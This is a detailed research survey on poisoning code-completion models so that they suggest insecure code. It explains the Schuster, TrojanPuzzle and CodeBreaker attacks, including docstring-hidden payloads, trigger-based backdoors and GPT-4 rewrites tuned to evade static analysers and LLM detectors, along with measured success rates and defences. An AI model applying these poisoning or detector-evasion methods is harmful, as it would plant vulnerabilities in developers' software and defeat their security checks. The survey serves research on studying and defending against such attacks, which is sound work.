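# Poisoned code-completion models and vulnerabilities that detectors miss

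## How code-completion models are poisoned and how vulnerable code is detected

A code-completion model is a language model that continues a piece of code from the text before it. Programmers use these models through tools like GitHub Copilot and Cursor, which suggest the next line or the rest of a function as the programmer types. A company can adapt a general model to its own work by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Much of the code in these datasets comes from public repositories on GitHub, where anyone can publish. In data poisoning, an attacker exploits this openness by placing crafted examples in the training data so that the finished model suggests insecure code in situations the attacker chooses.

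The payload is the insecure code that the attacker wants the model to suggest. It is of little use if the victim's security tools catch it, and much of the research concerns how payloads evade detection and how to detect them. In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) presented CodeBreaker, an attack that also rewrites the payload so that detectors no longer flag it. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) described a defence called CodeScan, tested it on four attacks and ranked CodeBreaker the strongest of them. The two papers share two authors, so the ranking is not independent.

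### The main example: cross-site scripting

Both papers use cross-site scripting, a flaw that web developers have known about for decades. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaw types, lists it as CWE-79.

Suppose a website asks visitors for their name and shows it on a page by inserting whatever they typed into the page's HTML, the markup that a browser reads. If somebody types a script instead of a name and the program inserts it unchanged, the browser of the next person to open that page may run the script, which can then act on the site with that person's login. To prevent this, the program can escape the text before inserting it, which means replacing characters that have a special meaning in HTML, such as angle brackets, with codes that only display those characters.

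In Flask, a popular Python framework for web applications, the standard function for filling in an HTML page template escapes the text automatically. A programmer can also call the underlying template engine, Jinja2, directly, but then escaping is off by default. The direct call is the payload in the CWE-79 experiments. It is valid Python and fits the surrounding code, so a programmer skimming the suggestion has little reason to stop. For ordinary input, such as the name "Anna", it also produces the same page as the safe version, so tests with that kind of input pass.

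### Next-token prediction and the training loss

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a name or a bracket. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The completion tool picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the tool usually picks with some randomness, the same prompt can yield safe code on one attempt and unsafe code on another. Poisoning changes how often unsafe code is suggested, and measuring this change requires sampling many completions.

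Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce a quantity called the loss:

L = −Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)

The sum runs over all tokens in the training text, and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss (with natural logarithms), while one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Each training step adjusts the model to make the observed token more likely and the alternatives less likely. The adjustment to the observed token's score is proportional to 1 − p, so it is largest when the model gave that token a low probability, as a clean model would for an insecure call that it would hardly ever write.

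No term in the formula represents security. Veracode, which sells code-scanning software, makes the same point in its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026): "The model learns from frequency, not correctness."

Suppose a context occurs N times in the training data, and an insecure token follows it k times. If the model gives that token probability q, these N cases add −k log q − (N − k) log(1 − q) to the loss, which is smallest at q = k/N. Training therefore pulls q towards the proportion an attacker can achieve in that context, whatever the size of the rest of the dataset.

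A tiny share of poisoned files can matter because few clean files contain the kind of code the attacker targets. In the CodeBreaker experiments, Yan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2%) came from the attacker, 140 with the payload and 20 with the safe version. The other files were drawn at random from a pool of 432,243. Only 536 files in that pool used Flask's safe template function, so the draw would contain about 99 of them. The attacker's insecure files therefore make up roughly 54% of the training files that bear on Flask templates (140 of about 259). The pool held just 10 files with the insecure call, so clean data would have given the model almost no examples of it.

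The 54% does not predict how the model will behave. Fine-tuning lasted at most three passes over the data, which may not be enough to minimize the loss, and the model's earlier training still influences its output. The context also differs from file to file. But the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns from one Flask file carries over to similar files. The attacker relies on this, because the victim's code will never match the poisoned files word for word.

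### Poisoning with and without a trigger

In the simplest version of the attack, the poisoned files pair ordinary code with the payload. The model then tends to suggest the payload whenever a programmer writes similar code, and the attacker doesn't need to influence what the programmer types. But the attacker risks discovery, because anyone who tests the model on a few ordinary Flask functions has a fair chance of seeing the insecure call.

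A backdoor makes the payload depend on a trigger, a distinctive feature such as a phrase in a comment or a particular line of code. The attacker puts the trigger in the files that carry the payload and leaves it out of the safe ones. The k/N calculation then gives a different result for each case, because nearly every example with the trigger continues with the payload and nearly every example without it continues safely. A model that learns both patterns will look normal in most tests. In practice the separation is imperfect, and how often the model produces the payload without the trigger depends on the trigger chosen.

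Yan and colleagues point out in the CodeScan paper that both versions of the attack on code models depend on context in a way that attacks on chat models often do not. A trigger for the Flask payload works only if the prompt also calls for a web page, so it does nothing while the programmer is sorting a list. In the version without a trigger, the surrounding task alone activates the payload.

Many papers call both versions poisoning, and the CodeBreaker paper treats a backdoor as a special case of it. "Backdoor" here means hidden behaviour in the model, rather than the older software-security sense of a hidden way into a program. The code the model produces may contain any kind of flaw.

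### What the attacker and the victim can do

A threat model defines what the attacker and defender can do, and an attack's results hold only under those assumptions. Here the attacker controls only a small number of public files and cannot alter the training procedure or modify the finished model. Yan and colleagues say CodeBreaker would also work for an attacker who tampers with a model directly, but they chose to poison the training data because that is harder.

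The attacker must get those files into someone's training dataset. The CodeBreaker experiments imitate a common way of gathering code. The researchers took Python repositories with at least 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and kept the top 1,000 from each quarter between 2017 and 2022. Filtering by stars gives little protection, since an attacker can inflate them. Whether this and other routes work outside the laboratory is a separate question.

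Before training, the victim can scan the collected files, discard any with known flaws, and strip out comments. After training, they can scan the model's suggestions. An attack can pass one check and fail the other, for instance if the attacker hides the payload in the training files but the model later writes it out in plain form. The CodeBreaker threat model assumes that the victim can run both checks and that the attacker does not know which detectors the victim uses. Disguised code therefore has to get past tools that the attacker may never have tested it on.

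"The victim" can also mean either a company that fine-tunes its own model and has the training files, or a developer who rents access to someone else's model and sees only its output. The CodeScan paper assumes that its defender, like this developer, sees only the output.

### Static analysis

Static analysis checks code for known flaws without running it. The CodeBreaker study used five static analysis tools: Semgrep, CodeQL and Bandit, which it lists as open source, and the commercial Snyk Code and SonarCloud. Such tools apply rules, usually at least one for each type of flaw. Yan and colleagues sorted the rules for 247 flaws by whether they rely on string matching, constant analysis or dataflow analysis.

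A harmless example shows the difference. Imagine a print shop with a rule that its software must never print on red paper.

- **String matching** searches the program's text for a forbidden pattern, such as the word "red" inside a print command. It is fast and takes no account of what the program does.
- **Constant analysis** works out the fixed value that a setting holds. If the top of the file defines the house colour as red and the print command mentions only "house colour", a constant analysis can connect the two.
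- **Dataflow analysis** follows a value through the program. The colour might come from a customer's order form, pass through several functions and end up at the printer. The tool traces the path from where the value enters to where it could do harm, and raises an alarm unless some step on the way screens out red.

The CodeBreaker researchers chose one flaw to represent each method, and the CodeScan study used the same three. Cross-site scripting represents dataflow analysis because the flaw depends on how a visitor's input reaches the page. Disabled certificate checking (CWE-295), which leaves a program unable to confirm which server it has connected to, represents constant analysis. A program that accepts connections on every network interface of its machine (CWE-200) represents string matching.

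No static tool can be right about every program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. For any program P that never prints, we can build a new program that runs P and then prints one sheet on red paper. The new program breaks the shop's rule against red paper exactly when P stops, so a perfect checker for that rule would also decide whether P stops, which Turing showed to be impossible. Henry Rice generalised the argument in 1953 to every non-trivial question about what programs do, including whether a visitor's script can reach the page.

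A static analysis tool that flags any code it cannot prove safe produces many false alarms, while a more lenient one misses real flaws. Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) calls this trade-off fundamental to static analysis and describes the compromise in the company's own scanner, which follows data between functions but does not track the order of statements or which branch of the program runs.

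Turing's result rules out a single tool that is right about all programs, but it does not make any particular piece of rewritten code undetectable. Once someone has seen how a vulnerability was disguised, they can often write a rule to detect it. A disguise succeeds because the people who wrote the existing rules did not anticipate it, or judged that covering it would cause too many false alarms.

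### Asking a language model

The alternative is to show the code to a large language model and ask whether it contains a vulnerability. LLM-based detection needs no rule for each pattern. The model can use variable names, comments and what it has learned about how programmers normally use a library, and it may recognise a dangerous operation in an unfamiliar form. Yan and colleagues cite several studies in which such detectors beat static tools, so they consider them the harder test.

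LLM-based detection follows no fixed rule that anyone can inspect, and code that it does not flag may still be unsafe. Its strength also depends on which model is used, and when. CodeBreaker tuned its most heavily disguised payloads against GPT-4. In the CodeScan paper, Yan and colleagues report that newer models such as GPT-5 now recognise some payloads that got past GPT-4. A 2024 result about evading "LLM-based detection" is therefore about the models of that year and may not hold for later ones. Attackers can use the newer models too, so the comparison does not settle whether attackers or defenders gain in the long run.

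### How often unpoisoned models write insecure code

Models that nobody has attacked also often write insecure code. In the most recent tests, from October 2026, Veracode (2026) found a known flaw in 38% of the tasks completed by 18 models, down from 44% in July. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol did best, with 73% of their completions passing.

The test is relevant here because it is a completion test. Veracode removes part of a function's body, leaves a comment describing what the missing code should do, and asks the model to fill the gap. The 80 tasks are spread evenly over four programming languages and four types of flaw, and each has both a safe and an unsafe solution. The prompts do not mention security. Veracode judges the results with its own scanner, and it sells scanning, so it has an interest in a high number. It also deliberately chose tasks where a flaw is possible, so the 38% figure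 does not estimate how much everyday code is insecure.

Cross-site scripting is among the weakest categories. Models avoided it in only 18% of the relevant tasks, compared with 84% for SQL injection, where user input alters a database query. (The four category figures average about 50%, well under October's overall pass rate of 62%, so they evidently include older models.) According to Veracode's July report, a safe database query looks the same wherever it occurs, so a model can learn it as a pattern. But safe handling of a visitor's text depends on where the text came from, and a model given only a single function often lacks that information.

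Other measurements differ widely, mostly because they sample different code and count flaws differently. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave 500 prompts to each of seven somewhat older models and classified an average of 55.8% of the outputs as vulnerable. *BaxBench*, a 2025 benchmark, used working exploits instead of scanners to test the finished programs, and the exploits succeeded against about half of the programs that otherwise worked correctly. The rates look lower for code already in use. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a survey by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI tools and reports that 12.1% had at least one detectable flaw, though it is unclear from the wording whether that is a share of all the files or only the Python files.

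Passing a security scanner can also be weak evidence that code is good. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three methods meant to make models write safer code. It accepted an output as secure and functional only if the output passed checks by two static tools, a language model and a set of executable tests. By that standard, static analysers had overestimated security by a factor of 7 to 21. Much of the excess was code that did not work at all, as 37% to 60% of the outputs labelled secure failed to function. The factor is therefore a poor guide to how often a scanner misses a genuine flaw.

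Because of this background rate of insecure suggestions, neither a single insecure suggestion nor a high overall rate of them proves poisoning. A specific payload would be evidence if it appeared far more often than in a comparable clean model, or far more often with a trigger than without one. The general rate is the wrong baseline for that comparison because it covers every flaw in a category, while a payload is one particular piece of code. In the Flask case, the clean baseline should be low because the insecure call rarely appears in ordinary repositories. The attack experiments accordingly use prompts for which an unpoisoned model is expected to choose the safe function.

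## The first attacks: exposed insecure code, then code hidden in comments

Research on poisoned code completion started about a year before GitHub released Copilot. Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) attacked two kinds of completion model in *You Autocomplete Me*. Pythia was a small neural network available as an extension to Microsoft's Visual Studio editor. It read each program as an abstract syntax tree (AST), a representation of the program's grammatical structure. It predicted only attributes, the names that follow a dot in Python code. GPT-2, a general language model from OpenAI with over 100 million parameters, read code as plain text, including the comments, and could suggest any token. The researchers trained their own version of each model on 2,800 popular Python repositories.

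They looked for places where a programmer has to pick one option from a short list and where a bad option still runs without error. They settled on three:

- **Encryption mode.** The AES cipher encrypts data in blocks of fixed size. In ECB mode it treats each block separately, so identical blocks of data produce identical blocks of ciphertext, and an eavesdropper can see where the data repeats.
- **Protocol version.** SSLv3 is an obsolete protocol for secure connections, and someone positioned between the two computers can exploit it to steal login details. In Python its name differs by a single character from SSLv23, the option most programs use, which despite its name excludes SSLv3.
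- **Iteration count.** A program that turns a password into an encryption key repeats a calculation many times to slow down anyone guessing passwords. The paper cites a recommended minimum of 1,000 repetitions, and the payload is a much lower number. Pythia does not predict numbers, so the researchers tried this one only on GPT-2.

### Poisoning the weights or the data

Schuster and colleagues compared two ways to poison a model. In model poisoning, an attacker with access to a trained model fine-tunes it on crafted files. Someone who controls an editor plug-in or the training server could do this. Developers may have no way of noticing, because they usually record every change to their code but not changes to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In data poisoning, the attacker can only add files to public repositories.

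Most attacks used crafted sets of 800 to 2,400 files, but the attempt to target a single repository by poisoning GPT-2's data used 6,000. To measure the effect, Schuster and colleagues inserted lines that call for one of the three choices into real files and recorded how often the model's top suggestion was the insecure option. The table gives the results for GPT-2. Its last two columns cover attacks meant to make the insecure option appear in only one repository.

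| Insecure option | Before the attack | All files, weights poisoned | All files, data poisoned | One repository, weights poisoned (target / others) | One repository, data poisoned (target / others) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB mode | 0% | 100% | 100% | 73.6% / 0.3% | 49.5% / 22.0% |
| SSLv3 | 2.2% | 93.0% | 90.5% | 69.6% / 0.8% | 46.3% / 25.0% |
| Low iteration count | 0.6% | 100% | 77.4% | 71.5% / 0.1% | 37.7% / 25.4% |

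When the attack was aimed at all users, data poisoning worked nearly as well as direct access to the weights. ECB was already among GPT-2's top five suggestions in every test file before poisoning, so the attack only had to move it up the list, a smaller change than you might infer from the percentages. In Pythia, data poisoning made SSLv3 the top suggestion in 39.5% of files, up from zero, but never made ECB the top suggestion.

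The poisoned models still completed ordinary code well. In 92.6% to 92.9% of cases, the top five suggestions from GPT-2 after data poisoning included the attribute that the programmer had used, compared with 92.7% for the clean model. A company that checked only this accuracy would not have noticed the poisoning.

### Attacks on one repository or developer

An attacker can target one company's software while everyone else sees normal suggestions. The attack uses text that appears near the top of most of the target's files and almost nowhere else, such as a copyright notice, an author's name or the name of an internal module. Poisoned files with this text use the insecure option, while files without it use the secure one. This creates a backdoor triggered by text the victim already writes. Such text is easy to find. Among more than 200 repositories, three or fewer such features covered over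 half the files in 60% of repositories when comments were included, and in 50% when they were not.

An attacker with access to the weights could almost perfectly separate the target's files from others. In one case study, which targeted a small client-server program, GPT-2's probability of suggesting ECB at the first encryption call rose from 3.8% to 100%, while its average in unrelated files fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. A tester without the target's files would have found the poisoned model safer than the original.

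Data poisoning separated the two groups much less well. The insecure option also became the top suggestion in 22% to 25% of files from other repositories, where a tester could come across it. The two attacks probably differ because an attacker with access to the weights can train the model on the security choice alone, whereas ordinary training spreads the loss over every token in the poisoned files. The evidence is also thinner, since each data-poisoning figure for a single target comes from only three repositories.

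### The defences Schuster and colleagues tried

Schuster and colleagues concluded that existing defences were largely ineffective. A tool that measures the similarity of software might have revealed that someone was imitating the target's code, but it matched an average of 42 lines between the target and the poisoned files, fewer than the 46 it matched between the target and random files. Two methods for finding outliers in the model's internal representations discarded much of the clean data and still let many poisoned files through.

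Fine-pruning worked better than that verdict suggests. The defender disables the parts of the network that clean code rarely activates, then fine-tunes the model on data known to be clean. In GPT-2 models trained on poisoned data, this cut the share of files with ECB as the top suggestion from 100% to zero, and the share with SSLv3 from 90.5% to 0.1%. But fine-pruning requires a clean dataset, and it lowered accuracy by up to 2.3 percentage points for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Pythia, a larger drop than the attack caused.

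The simplest defence is to search the training files for the payload. The attacker writes ECB or SSLv3 openly into ordinary code, so a defender who suspects a particular option can search for its name. Static analysis tools already have rules for many such options, and attackers designed the next attacks to evade those rules.

### Hiding the payload in documentation

*TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) updated the earlier attack for models that write whole lines and functions. The updated version, called Simple, takes real files that use a safe function and replaces that function with an insecure one. One of its payloads was the direct Jinja2 call from the cross-site scripting example. When the researchers ran Semgrep's existing rule for that call on the poisoned files, it found every one.

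The first new attack, Covert, moves the poisoned example out of the working code and into a docstring, the text that documents a Python function or file. Static analysis tools generally ignore docstrings because they never run and so cannot make the program unsafe.

During training, a token in a docstring counts as much towards the loss as one in a working function, and what the model learns from documentation can carry over to working code with a similar sequence of tokens. The model might still have learned to produce the payload only when writing documentation, but in the researchers' tests Covert did almost exactly as well as Simple.

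Covert still leaves the complete payload in the file, where a plain text search would find it. TrojanPuzzle, the attack that gives the paper its title, leaves out the most suspicious word. A model can still learn to produce that word. Suppose a model is trained on thousands of form letters that begin "Dear Anna" or "Dear Tom" and end "We look forward to seeing you," followed by the same name. The model learns to repeat the name from the greeting at the end. Given a letter that begins "Dear Zelda", it will end with "Zelda", even if none of the training letters contained that name.

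TrojanPuzzle relies on the same kind of copying. In each poisoned file, a filler word stands where the missing part of the payload belongs, and the same word appears earlier in the file. The filler varies between files, and the model learns to copy the word from the earlier place into the payload. When a programmer's code has the missing word in the earlier place, the model copies it and completes the payload. Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, are well suited to this because their attention mechanism lets each prediction draw directly on earlier tokens.

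The attack therefore works only if the victim's code already contains the missing word. Aghakhani and colleagues counted how often this happens in files that call for each of the four payloads they tested:

- **Cross-site scripting (CWE-79).** 98% of the relevant files contained the word, because programmers import Flask's safe template function by name, and that name includes it.
- **Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502).** The program loads a data file in a way that lets the file's author run commands. 92% of files qualified.
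- **Path traversal (CWE-22).** A visitor asks for a file and receives one from outside the intended folder. 88% qualified.
- **SQL injection (CWE-89).** The payload resembles the recommended safe form of a database query but remains open to attack. Only 37% qualified.

The paper's conference reviewers were concerned about this dependence and the attack's modest success rate. They had asked for a demonstration on another flaw, improper input validation (CWE-20), which the researchers did not provide. Aghakhani and colleagues conceded that the method does not suit every vulnerability, but said they had left out CWE-20 because they had found no real code in which it would naturally arise and did not want to test on invented examples.

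### What changed in January 2024

The paper first appeared in January 2023 and was substantially revised a year later. According to Yan and colleagues, who reproduced both versions for the CodeBreaker paper, the original attacks used an explicit trigger, either a phrase or a line of code, and included safe examples without it. The revision dropped the trigger and the safe examples, so every poisoned file carries the payload and the programming task alone activates it.

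This makes the attack easier to set off but removes the concealment that a trigger provides. The revision also weakens one criticism in the CodeBreaker paper, that TrojanPuzzle is hard to activate because the prompt must contain a specific word. For three of the four flaws, that word is nearly always in the prompt already, though the criticism still applies to SQL injection.

### How often the attacks succeeded

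The results below come from the revised version. Aghakhani and colleagues fine-tuned CodeGen, a family of code models from Salesforce, on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poisoned. The poisoned files came from ten originals, each copied 16 times. TrojanPuzzle needs the copies for its filler words, and the researchers used the same number for Simple and Covert to keep the comparison fair. They note that a real attacker using Simple or Covert would probably do better with more varied files, so the test may understate how well both attacks work.

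For each flaw, they took 40 files the model had not seen, cut each one off just before the safe function and asked the model for completions. They counted a prompt as a success if at least one of the first 10 (or 50) completions contained the exact payload. They repeated this at three levels of randomness and reported the highest success rate, which favours the attacker. The table averages the results over the four flaws and three passes through the training data.

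| Attack | Small model, 10 completions | Small model, 50 completions | Small model, 10 completions, 160,000 files | Large model, 10 completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 41.9% | 56.9% | 36.3% | 35.4% |
| Covert | 41.3% | 54.6% | 34.8% | 34.6% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 20.4% | 38.5% | 20.0% | 18.5% |

The small model has 350 million parameters and the large one 2.7 billion. Both are tiny by today's standards, and the size range between them is too narrow to predict what would happen in a current model.

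The percentages are the share of prompts for which at least one completion contained the payload, not the share of all completions that did. If every completion had the same chance p of containing the payload, the chance of at least one in ten would be 1 − (1 − p)^10. A success rate of 41.9% would then imply a p of about 5%, and 50 completions would succeed on about 93% of prompts. The measured rate for 50 completions is only 56.9%, so the risk must be very uneven, with some prompts producing the payload often and others hardly ever.

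Poisoning also doesn't explain all of these successes. Before fine-tuning, the small model already produced the path traversal payload within ten completions for 12.5% of prompts and the SQL injection payload for 2.5%, but it never produced the other two. The average over the four flaws is just under 4%, so poisoning still explains most of the successes.

Path traversal and deserialization flaws were the easiest to plant, and cross-site scripting flaws were the hardest. Aghakhani and colleagues attribute this to how common each payload already was in existing code. The insecure Jinja2 call used for cross-site scripting occurred 7 times in their 18,310 repositories, compared with 504 times for the path traversal payload and 87 for the deserialization payload, so the model started with a much lower probability for the Jinja2 call.

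The k/N calculation from the previous section suggests another reason. Judging by how common the safe functions were, a sample of 80,000 files would contain about 440 with Flask's safe template function but only about 30 with the safe counterpart to the path traversal payload. The 160 poisoned files would make up roughly 27% of the relevant files for the template function and 85% for path traversal. (The safe template function was rarer in the CodeBreaker dataset, so the poisoned share was higher there.) The poisoned share cannot be the whole explanation, because by the same estimate it was only about 36% for deserialization, and that attack worked well.

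The calculation may also help explain why extra clean data made little difference. When the researchers tripled the training set for path traversal to 240,000 files and kept the same 160 poisoned ones, the best success rate fell from 80% to 77.5% for Simple and did not change for the other two attacks. Even in the larger set, the poisoned files would have outnumbered the relevant clean ones by nearly two to one. Aghakhani and colleagues suggest instead that large models readily memorise rare examples, and both explanations could be correct.

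More training on the poisoned data did not help the attacker. On path traversal, Simple's success rate within ten completions was 72.5% or 80% after two passes (the paper is inconsistent) and fell to 45% after ten passes. The researchers had expected the reverse, since image classifiers fit poisoned data more closely the longer they train.

General tests of coding ability could not reliably identify poisoned models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, the small poisoned models solved 14.6% within 50 attempts after the third pass of fine-tuning, while a cleanly fine-tuned model solved 17.7%, a difference of about five problems. Among the large models, the poisoned versions did better, solving about 34.5% compared with 31.7% for the clean one.

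Fine-pruning was much less effective than it had been on GPT-2. Aghakhani and colleagues disabled 4% of the neurons in one part of each layer and fine-tuned the model for ten passes on 10,000 clean files. On path traversal, this lowered the success rate within ten completions from 80% to 55% for Simple and from 55% to 25% for TrojanPuzzle. The earlier study had disabled 80% of the units in the last layer, so the results are not directly comparable. When ten of the 10,000 supposedly clean files were poisoned, the success rates after three passes were no lower than before the defence.

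### Removing comments before training

Yan and colleagues raise two objections to Covert and TrojanPuzzle. One is that fine-tuning does not always require comments and documentation, so a victim can delete them first. Deletion would stop both attacks because the model cannot learn from text it never receives. It would not stop Simple, whose payload is in the working code, but a company could also stop that attack by scanning the code with a static analysis tool that has a rule for the payload.

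The filter has to remove docstrings as well as ordinary comments. Python marks ordinary comments with a hash sign, but a docstring is a string in the program, so a filter that removes only lines with a hash sign would leave it in place.

Many companies will have good reason to keep this text. Programmers often describe what they want in a comment and let the tool write the code, and a model learns to do this from files that contain both comments and code. Aghakhani and colleagues expected victims to keep comments for this reason, citing research from industry and universities on how much comments matter for code suggestion. The objection is strongest for a company that only wants its model to continue existing code, not to follow instructions in comments.

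Short of deleting all documentation, a defender can search whole files, documentation included, for known insecure calls. This would find Covert's payload but miss TrojanPuzzle's, which never appears in full, unless the defender knows which fragments to look for. The defender could also delete only documentation that reads like program code and keep the plain-language explanations, but this would remove genuine usage examples. All of these defenses require control over the training data, which a developer who rents someone else's model does not have.

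### Checking the suggestions

The other objection, which applies to all three attacks, is that the model has to write out the payload in full for it to do any harm. However well the attacker hid the payload in the training data, the output is ordinary insecure code. In the CodeBreaker experiments, static analysis and GPT-4 flagged every insecure suggestion that Simple, Covert and TrojanPuzzle produced. Checking the output requires no access to the training data, so a developer who rents a model can do it too. A scan of the finished program before release would also find the insecure code.

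The attacks succeed where nobody runs such a scan. Aghakhani and colleagues assume the victim accepts suggestions with little checking. They cite an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with access to a code-suggestion model produced more vulnerabilities than people without it. Most of the ten participants in the CodeBreaker user study also pasted in suggestions without examining them closely. Such habits matter much more in a small project with no scanner, or on a team that has learned to ignore its scanner's warnings, than in a company that automatically scans all code and blocks whatever the scanner flags.

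A scan also finds only what its rules cover, and the payload need not be a security flaw. Aghakhani and colleagues give the example of a cloud provider that poisons a model to recommend its own libraries over a competitor's. No vulnerability scanner would flag that code, so they argue for defences against the poisoning itself. Even when a scan catches an insecure suggestion, the model remains poisoned and may offer the same code to the next programmer. Unpoisoned models also write insecure code regularly, so a team that sees the warning will probably fix the line and keep using the model.

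## CodeBreaker: why rewritten vulnerabilities pass detectors

An attacker using CodeBreaker rewrites the insecure call before planting it, so that a scan of the model's suggestions will miss it. The result is a disguised vulnerability, insecure code that behaves as before but is no longer flagged by a detector. The model learns the rewritten form and later suggests it, so the same rewrite hides the vulnerability in both the training files and the suggestions.

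### One behaviour, many forms

A static analysis rule describes the forms a flaw usually takes, based on what its author has seen in insecure programs. But very different code can behave the same way. In the print shop from the first section, a rule that searches print commands for the word "red" will miss a command that asks for "the colour of a ripe tomato", even though the paper still comes out red. If the shop adds tomatoes to the rule, someone can still get around it by writing "the colour of a London bus".

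More sophisticated rules have similar gaps. Constant analysis can work out a colour only through the kinds of calculation its designers programmed it to handle. Dataflow analysis can report a path only if it can follow the colour all the way from the order form to the printer.

Language models also learn from the usual forms of code, and *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) attributes their weakness as detectors to this. They rely heavily on regularities in names, layout and data representation, and much less on working out what the program does when it runs.

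An attacker has an advantage because they need only one form that the detectors miss, while a defender has to anticipate all of them. Three requirements limit this advantage: the rewrite must still work, be short enough for a completion model to learn and reproduce, and look ordinary to a programmer. Most ways to rewrite a few lines of code fail at least one of these requirements.

### How CodeBreaker chooses a rewrite

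Yan and colleagues automated the search. GPT-4 proposes rewrites, detectors filter them, and the candidates that evade the most tools with the least alteration go into the next round. To measure alteration, the researchers compare the abstract syntax trees of the two versions:

similarity = 1 − d(original, rewrite)

Here d is the edit distance between the trees, roughly the number of changes needed to turn one into the other, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Identical code scores 1. Changes to spacing don't affect the score because they don't change the tree.

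The score is only a rough guide to how suspicious the code looks. An otherwise unchanged function with one bizarre line can score 0.9, and a reviewer may still notice the line. The same edit also scores higher when the comparison includes more of the surrounding code.

To get past LLM-based detection, GPT-4 disguises the code further until a language model acting as the detector usually stops reporting the flaw.

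As published, neither stage automatically runs the rewritten code to confirm that the flaw is still there. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to preserve the code's behaviour and limited how much the more heavily disguised versions could differ from the original. But a rewrite that accidentally removed the flaw would also pass the detectors, so the pass rates below may include a few harmless programs.

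### Why a fixed list of changes does worse

Programs that rewrite code automatically existed long before GPT-4. To see what GPT-4 added, Yan and colleagues replaced it with a fixed set of 20 transformations and left the rest of the search unchanged. They ran each version five times on the three main flaws. The table gives the share of all rewrites that each tool failed to flag.

| Flaw | Source of rewrites | Semgrep | Snyk Code | Bandit | SonarCloud | CodeQL |
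|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | Fixed set | 0% | 12.9% | 100% | 100% | 12.9% |
| Cross-site scripting | GPT-4 | 85.5% | 85.5% | 100% | 100% | 61.8% |
| Disabled certificate checking | Fixed set | 15.7% | 5.9% | 15.7% | 11.8% | 2.0% |
| Disabled certificate checking | GPT-4 | 89.7% | 88.8% | 100% | 94.4% | 79.4% |
| Open network interfaces | Fixed set | 31.0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
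| Open network interfaces | GPT-4 | 84.3% | 100% | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |

The attacker wants a rewrite that passes all five tools. The fixed set produced no such rewrites for cross-site scripting or open network interfaces, and 2 out of 102 for certificate checking.

GPT-4's flexibility explains part of the difference. It can write the same Python in many ways, and its successful rewrites included operations that the fixed set lacked. The search could only combine operations in that set, and for two of the flaws, no combination it tried was enough.

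The location of a change also matters, because a rule checks only a few places in the code. A change anywhere else lowers the similarity score without affecting detection. The fixed transformations applied wherever the code allowed, and even one of the two successful rewrites included changes elsewhere that did not help it evade detection. GPT-4 could limit its changes to the part of the snippet that affected detection.

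Commercial-style obfuscators, which make source code hard to read, had similar problems. The researchers tried one that could only scramble an entire file, not a chosen line or word. Another could only rename things and add junk code.

However, the comparison is set up in GPT-4's favour. Quiring and colleagues compiled the catalogue of 36 transformations in 2019 to disguise who wrote a C or C++ program, and half of the 20 used here had to be adapted or reimplemented for Python. The search also picked transformations at random, while GPT-4 received a description of the rule it had to evade and a hand-prepared example.

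Replacing that example with a better one raised the share of rewrites that passed CodeQL from 26% to 92%, among cross-site scripting rewrites that had already passed the first three tools. Yan and colleagues drew on their study of the rules for 247 flaws to write such examples. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 with expert guidance beats random choices from a fixed list, but not how well an attacker without that expertise would do.

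### Fifteen flaws and five static tools

The researchers then extended the test to 15 flaws, five for each of the three kinds of static rule, and generated 50 rewrites of each. The search needed an average of 3.0 to 4.2 rounds to find ten rewrites that passed.

Semgrep, Bandit and Snyk Code missed every one of these rewrites wherever they had a rule for the flaw. That was inevitable, because the search used those three tools as its filter and discarded anything they caught. CodeQL and SonarCloud took no part in the search, so their results are the informative ones:

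- **CodeQL** missed between 62% and 100% of the rewrites, depending on the flaw, and 94% on average. It missed all 50 for eight of the 15 flaws. It did best on a program that trusts an unknown server's key without checking it (62% missed) and on encryption keys that are too short (82%).
- **SonarCloud** missed between 94% and 100% on the 13 flaws for which it had a rule.

SonarCloud's figures are weak evidence of the quality of the rewrites, and CodeQL was the harder test. In the earlier comparison, SonarCloud had also missed all the code that the fixed set produced for two of the three flaws, including code that most of the other tools caught.

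The two experiments together also suggest that the tools tend to miss the same rewrites. CodeQL missed 61.8% of all of GPT-4's rewrites of the cross-site scripting flaw, but 92% of those that had already passed the other three tools. For certificate checking, the corresponding figures were 79.4% and 98%. A company that adds a fourth scanner to its existing three may therefore gain less than it would expect from the scanner's overall detection rate.

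Rewriting a flaw to avoid one rule could in principle trigger another. To check this, Yan and colleagues ran all five tools with their full sets of security rules on 30 randomly selected flaws and found no new alarms.

Static tools also miss a lot of insecure code that nobody has disguised. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) reports a manual check of 44 samples of ordinary generated code, which found that three static analysers had each missed flaws in 12 to 19 of them. In *Poison with Style* (2026), Meta's CodeShield caught none of the insecure output for three of the four flaw types reported.

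### Language models as detectors in 2024

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so Yan and colleagues showed each heavily disguised payload to each model ten times. Across the 15 flaws, GPT-3.5 missed the target flaw in 146 of 150 scans and GPT-4 missed it in 129.

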